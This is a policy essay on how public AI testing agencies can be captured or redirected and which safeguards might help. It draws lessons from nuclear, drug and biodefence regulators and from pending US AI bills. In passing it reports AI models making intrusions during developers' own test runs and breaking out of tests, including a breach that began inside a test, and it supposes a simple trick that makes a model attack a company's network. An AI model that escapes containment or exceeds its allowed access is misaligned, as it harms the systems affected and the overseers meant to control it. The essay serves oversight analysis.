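### Reasons to expect an AI agency to do better

Emergent had no licensed rival, but AI developers compete fiercely. A company can gain when a public body exposes a competitor's faults, and a developer that refuses testing may look worse beside others that accept it. This competition should make it harder for one firm to control a testing body. It offers less protection against pressure for things the firms all want, such as longer notice before a finding is published or a shorter period of government access, because a dozen companies can agree on these fairly easily.

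OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted outside evaluators. This is evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which industry keeps its overseer short of resources.

But a firm may back an agency because it expects a mild one. CAISSI cannot block a release, and a developer can tell customers that the government has tested its model. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or drop them. A firm risks little by supporting an agency with those limits. A better test would be whether the firm still wanted the agency to grow after the agency had published damaging findings about the firm's own model, or after Congress had given the agency power to delay a release. CAISSI's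 recent evaluations have named only Chinese models, so the American firms have not yet faced that test.

AI differs from anthrax most in the feedback an agency gets, because AI incidents now happen every month. The prime minister told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Testers who predict that a model can break into a certain kind of network may find out within months whether they were right.

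That is a large advantage, and it probably makes a complete failure to notice less likely than it was for the stockpile. But incidents test the agency only if it wrote down its predictions beforehand, and outsiders can compare the two only if it publishes them. Much of the information also comes from the developers. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models only when it searched more than 140,000 of its test runs, a search no public body could have made. Frequent hacking incidents also provide little evidence about the rarest dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, for which a disaster may be the only feedback.

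These arguments support fairly high confidence that one dominant firm is less likely to capture the agency. The risk of redirection is almost unchanged, because competition between developers does not restrain a president.

### A serious fault shortly before a release

Suppose a public testing body with voluntary access finds, ten days before a release, that a simple trick gets a new model to carry out a complete attack on a company's network. It would normally tell the developer first, and this often works. According to Transformer, developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and none credits CAISSI. If the developer can fix the flaw in a week, everyone benefits and the public never hears about it.

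The difficulty starts when the developer disagrees. It may say that the trick is rare in practice or that its monitoring will catch misuse. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but they set different thresholds and judge their own systems against them.

The testing body can then brief ministers, who might telephone the company. In Washington that could be enough to stop the release, if the right people happened to listen, but in London a minister could only ask the company to stop it. The body could also publish a warning that doesn't describe the trick, or record its objection and let the release go ahead.

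Publishing puts the agency's future access at risk. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, told a California hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" so that companies keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026)). A public body with voluntary access is in a similar position, though taxpayers pay its salaries. It could lose access to the next model, early notice of new abilities, and informal help from the developer's engineers.

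The choice can be set out as a rough sum. Publishing is worthwhile if

d × S > q × F

where *d* is how much publishing raises the chance of a repair before release, *S* is how serious this fault is compared with an ordinary one, *q* is the chance of losing access, and *F* is the number of ordinary faults the body would have found and got repaired during the time it was shut out. Suppose that *d* is 40 percent and that the body normally gets six ordinary faults a year repaired at this developer. All the figures are invented except the 17 days, which is how long Britain went without access.

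| Situation | Chance of losing access | How long | Publishing pays if the fault is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, long exclusion | 50 percent | One year | 7.5 times as serious as an ordinary one |
| Voluntary access, short exclusion | 50 percent | 17 days | 0.35 times as serious |
| Legal right of access | 5 percent | One year | 0.75 times as serious |

A testing body would keep quiet about almost everything if it expected a long exclusion, but would have little reason to if it expected to be back within three weeks. The British exclusion was short, but it is a poor guide because the order came from a government that London could lobby, not from a company it had embarrassed. A testing body cannot know in advance how long an exclusion will last, and the resulting caution would not show in its published work.

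A legal right of access removes most of the threat, because a company that shut the testers out would face a fine. The European Commission first used its new powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After the agent incidents, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned restricting or recalling models, which Cornelißen (2026) considers a new step (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

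Even so, the European right might not help in this example, because it mainly covers models already on the market. TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, but got Anthropic's Mythos 5 five months after its announcement. Mythos arrived in September, the month after the Commission's powers began, so the law may have helped. Any fault found then would already have reached customers, and if the developer had also published the weights, nobody could have recalled the model.

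The right of access also doesn't settle who decides whether a model can be released. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator, rather than UK AISI, to have the power to delay or prohibit a release. UK AISI's testers could then keep a working relationship with developers while the regulator refused permission. But their findings would matter only if the regulator acted on them, and HHS failed to act on NIAID's doubts about VaxGen.

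## Which safeguards have been tried, and did they work?

After an agency fails, governments often reorganise it so that the people who promote an industry no longer regulate it. They have also paid for second suppliers, hired technical staff, restricted job moves, commissioned audits and written deadlines into law. Most of these reforms followed a disaster, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them.

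### Separating promotion from oversight

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the research to another agency. Many of the staff moved to the NRC and kept their old habits. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

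The break-up of the Minerals Management Service had a similar result. By October 2011, three agencies had replaced it, one to collect revenue, one to lease the seabed and one to enforce safety. The safety bureau no longer had a financial reason to keep companies drilling. But GAO reported in 2016 that the bureau had made little progress in fixing long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

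Japan went further in 2012. It closed NISA, the regulator that had let TEPCO delay its earthquake work, and set up an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new authority applied its stricter rules to existing reactors. In November 2024 it formally rejected a reactor's restart for the first time, because the operator could not rule out an active fault underneath. This is the best evidence that separating regulation from promotion can work, since NISA had let operators miss deadlines on much smaller matters.

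No Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, partly because of stricter regulation, though courts and local governments also caused some of the delay. American critics say the NRC holds back nuclear power too, noting that until 2023 no reactor had gone from application to operation entirely under its supervision. The NRC's caution is only part of the explanation, because utilities also had reasons to cancel orders when demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s and construction costs rose. Still, a regulator has a reason to say no, because it is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for plants that run well.

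Separation from industry also doesn't protect a regulator from politicians. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners.

The three main AI bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which would leave regulation and promotion in the same department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Commerce promotes American exports, and one of CAISI's current tasks is to encourage other countries to adopt American AI. Thomas would create a new agency instead, partly to leave CAISI's existing work undisturbed.

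### A second supplier, and staff who can check the work

A second supplier protects an agency from depending on one company for supply. Operation Warp Speed showed this with Covid-19 vaccines, and so did the smallpox vaccine that HHS bought from Bavarian Nordic for people who could not safely take the older one. HHS had committed $652 million to it by 2014, and when mpox, a related disease, spread in 2022, officials mainly used this vaccine. Supplies still ran short that summer, so a second supplier needs enough capacity as well as a licence.

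Buying from more than one supplier is of limited use to an AI testing body, because only the developer can supply its unreleased model. It could work for the tests, though. For example, CAISI could buy its chemistry questions from two firms so that it did not depend on Scale AI.

In-house experts are meant to reduce an agency's dependence on outside expertise. In 2014 Japan merged its nuclear regulator with the body that had given it technical support. After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress passed a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to approve Boeing's representatives individually again and set penalties for pressuring them. The FAA still depends on these representatives but now has more say over who they are. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against them.

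Expertise also has to reach the person who signs, which it failed to do in VaxGen's case.

### Limits on changing sides

American law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year. It also bars officials who handled a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for a year. Neither rule covers someone like Robert Kadlec, who consulted for Emergent before he took office. The usual remedy for people who move from industry into government is recusal from decisions about a former employer.

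After the 2010 spill, the offshore drilling agency told inspectors to keep away from the facilities of companies they had worked for in the previous two years. Its director acknowledged that this would be difficult for offices in small Gulf towns where oil was the main employer. Japan barred its new regulator's staff from returning to the ministries that promoted nuclear power, but allowed exceptions for the first five years because it needed those people.

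Such limits would have greater drawbacks in AI. If a developer pays $600,000 a year more than the government, a one-year ban on joining the developer would cost a departing tester $600,000, and some of the best candidates would never take the government job. Recusal would cost staff less, but it would keep a former Anthropic researcher away from the models she understands best.

The evidence on the revolving door supports a fairly light rule on staff moving to industry. Government lawyers who later joined defence law firms mostly pursued their cases hard, while patent examiners favoured their future employers. AI testing is more like the examiners' work, because outsiders see little of it. Publishing more results might therefore do as much good as a long ban on such moves, and it wouldn't put off recruits.

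### What audits change

An auditor can expose a failure but cannot make the agency fix it. GAO usually finds that agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years. The agencies that prepare for medical emergencies have carried out a smaller share.

GAO's 2007 audit of BioShield made three separate recommendations, and the government carried out one. GAO lists four, with two implemented, because it counts that one twice, once for each department it was addressed to. HHS took about three years to carry out GAO's 2023 recommendation on the reserved vaccine factories. All six of the HHS inspector general's 2023 recommendations on the stockpile were still open in April 2026. In total, the government carried out two of the ten recommendations, though the sample is small and some of the six may still be closed.

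A recommendation can also be marked "implemented" without evidence that it worked. GAO closed its recommendation on sharing anthrax vaccine when the two departments signed an agreement, before anyone could measure whether fewer doses expired. NASA responded to a 2014 audit by creating a planetary defence office, which still had only one full-time official in 2025. The inspector general's 2020 advice to seek more money for the asteroid survey had more effect, because Congress acted on it two years later.

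### Deadlines with money and without

| Mandate | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the asteroids over a kilometre wide (1994) | About $4 million a year | 95 percent found by 2013 |
| Find 90 percent of those over 140 metres by 2020 (2005) | No increase for four years | Under half found by early 2026 |
| Buy medical countermeasures (2004) | $5.6 billion in advance, with no target for products | 39 products in twenty years |
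| Review new drugs faster (1992) | Fees from drug companies | Much faster reviews |

Money alone does not explain the difference between the asteroid surveys, since the larger asteroids were far easier to find. The drug law is the clearest success. It let the FDA charge companies fees, use the money to hire reviewers and commit itself to deadlines. But faster reviews may have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the book on preventing capture, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA disputed their data.

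AI bills now include a riskier kind of deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a week after the November 2026 elections, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

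The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar deadline in another proposal, noting that such a rule is only as strong as the testers' capacity. In a hypothetical case where five developers each released a covered model every two months, the NSA would face 30 reviews a year. A staff able to run two 30-day reviews at a time could finish about 24. The other six models would be released unreviewed, and developers would learn that models submitted in busy months were more likely to avoid review.

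### What the AI proposals would fix

Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills by early December 2026, and any still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. The elections have improved the chances of passing such bills, though Democrats will still need Republican votes to override a veto. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

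Besides Gottheimer's bill, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act appeared in the weeks after the elections. The executive branch could adopt some changes on its own, such as those in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

| Proposal | Main failure it addresses | Weak point |
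|---|---|---|
| Put CAISSI into law (draft bill, June 2026) | Redirection by politicians | The commerce secretary still chooses its director |
| Right of access before release (American AI Security Act) | Dependence on developers for access | A late review lets the model through |
| Government testers inside companies (SAFE AI Act) | Dependence on developers for information | Testers may adopt the company's outlook |
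| Licence before release (MONITOR Act) | Developers judging their own models | Pressure to approve |
| Private verifiers and published audits (FRONTIER Act) | Too few government staff; secrecy | Developers hire the verifiers |
| Federal research centres as assessors (Federation of American Scientists) | One agency both setting and applying the standard | The centres depend on the Defense Department |

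The June draft of the Great American AI Act would establish CAISSI in statute within Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the centre's director would receive reports of serious incidents and license private verifiers. A secretary could no longer rewrite the centre's purpose in a day. But Collin Burns would have had no more protection, because the secretary would still appoint the director.

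The draft reportedly authorises $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 (Your AI Reference (2026), an automated summary), ten times CAISSI's present budget. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has stronger protection. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on its investments. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recommends similar protections for safety teams within AI companies, but notes that the law has been moving against independent agencies since the Supreme Court's decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. Having its own income may therefore protect a new AI agency more reliably than rules about dismissal.

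That income could come from industry. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, raises most of its $1.3 billion budget from fees, and Representative Pramila Jayapal would fund an AI authority from charter fees (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). An agency funded by a few large developers would lose much of its income if one failed, so it could come to worry about the developers' survival, as the Army once worried about BioPort's.

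The FRONTIER Act would also restrain politicians. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order, lasting up to 90 days, would require a written finding of that risk, and the developer could challenge either order in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. These orders would replace the sort of unpublished pressure that got Anthropic's Fable 5 switched off in June with decisions that Congress and the courts could examine.

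The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI developers to examine models even before the companies use them internally. This could have caught the kind of problem that appeared in 2026, when models broke out during the companies' own tests. It also responds to a concern raised by Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that outsiders find it harder to understand why models act as they do as the models grow more powerful.

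Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" in an outline for legislation on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Schiff (2026) had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors at every company, so that the safeguard would not depend on firms volunteering.

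The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and normally limits them to seven years at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. An AI evaluator who works beside the developer's staff, and might want a job there, would face the same danger of cultural capture. Rotating evaluators among five developers would help, although each company would worry that they might carry its secrets to the next.

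Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three main bills, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

**A duty to publish.** Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and redacted reports of a yearly independent audit. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks. The Act's summary lists no matching duty for the government's testers, so CAISI could go on naming only Chinese models, and officials could still order it to withhold a report.

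**Rules that can change**

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how quickly a mandate can miss the risks it is meant to cover. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and the breach began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

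The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending without going back to Congress, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law would miss those models. The SAFE draft is more flexible because CAISSI could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, but that flexibility would help little unless the agency's director wanted to use it.

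Another bill would direct CAISSI to track AI systems that carry out AI research, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. Without new funding, the centre would have to add this to its existing duties on $10 million a year.

### Who pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers.

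Supporters argue that private firms would do the work better. The Foundation for American Innovation expects verifiers to compete on their reputations, since developers would avoid slow, incompetent or expensive ones, and Commerce could revoke the licence of any that did biased work. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that private firms should do the testing because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. Gottheimer adds that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

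Competition can also push verifiers the wrong way, because a developer may avoid a strict one as readily as a slow one. The Gujarat auditors, whom the factories chose and paid, reported false readings until researchers changed both arrangements. A simple model shows when the threat of losing a licence is enough to keep a verifier honest. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients who pay equal fees. A damaging report carries a chance *s* that the client will leave. A soft report carries a chance *c* that the government will notice and withdraw the licence, which costs the verifier every client. Honesty pays if

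c × n > s

If *s* is 50 percent, a verifier with one client will be honest only if the government catches more than half of soft reports. With five clients, catching one in ten is enough. But a verifier with all five leading developers as clients would have no rivals, and Commerce would hesitate to close the only firm able to do the work. Officials faced the same problem with Emergent.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem by requiring GAO to report each year on verifiers' independence from industry, but GAO can only recommend changes. Under a stronger version, modelled on the Gujarat experiment, officials would assign verifiers, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work. Developers could still finance the fund through a compulsory levy, as long as they could not choose or drop their verifier.

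The Federation of American Scientists proposes a check that would not depend on developers' money. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the director's assessments. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would gain nothing from a developer's approval. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources. The centres would probably catch technical mistakes, but they might be slower to contradict the Defense Department, which also oversees the NSA. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

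States have tried their own versions. California's SB 813, still pending in April 2026, would set up a commission to license verifiers and give companies that pass verification some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that participation is voluntary, so the bill cannot stop a company from gaining an advantage by doing less. The bill would also give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, requires auditors to register with the state and lets people report misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers.

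The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules, but Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only weaker state audit rules. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act take the same position. Jacobs called that bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

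Audits will begin before any of these bills can pass. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Under the September accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditors.
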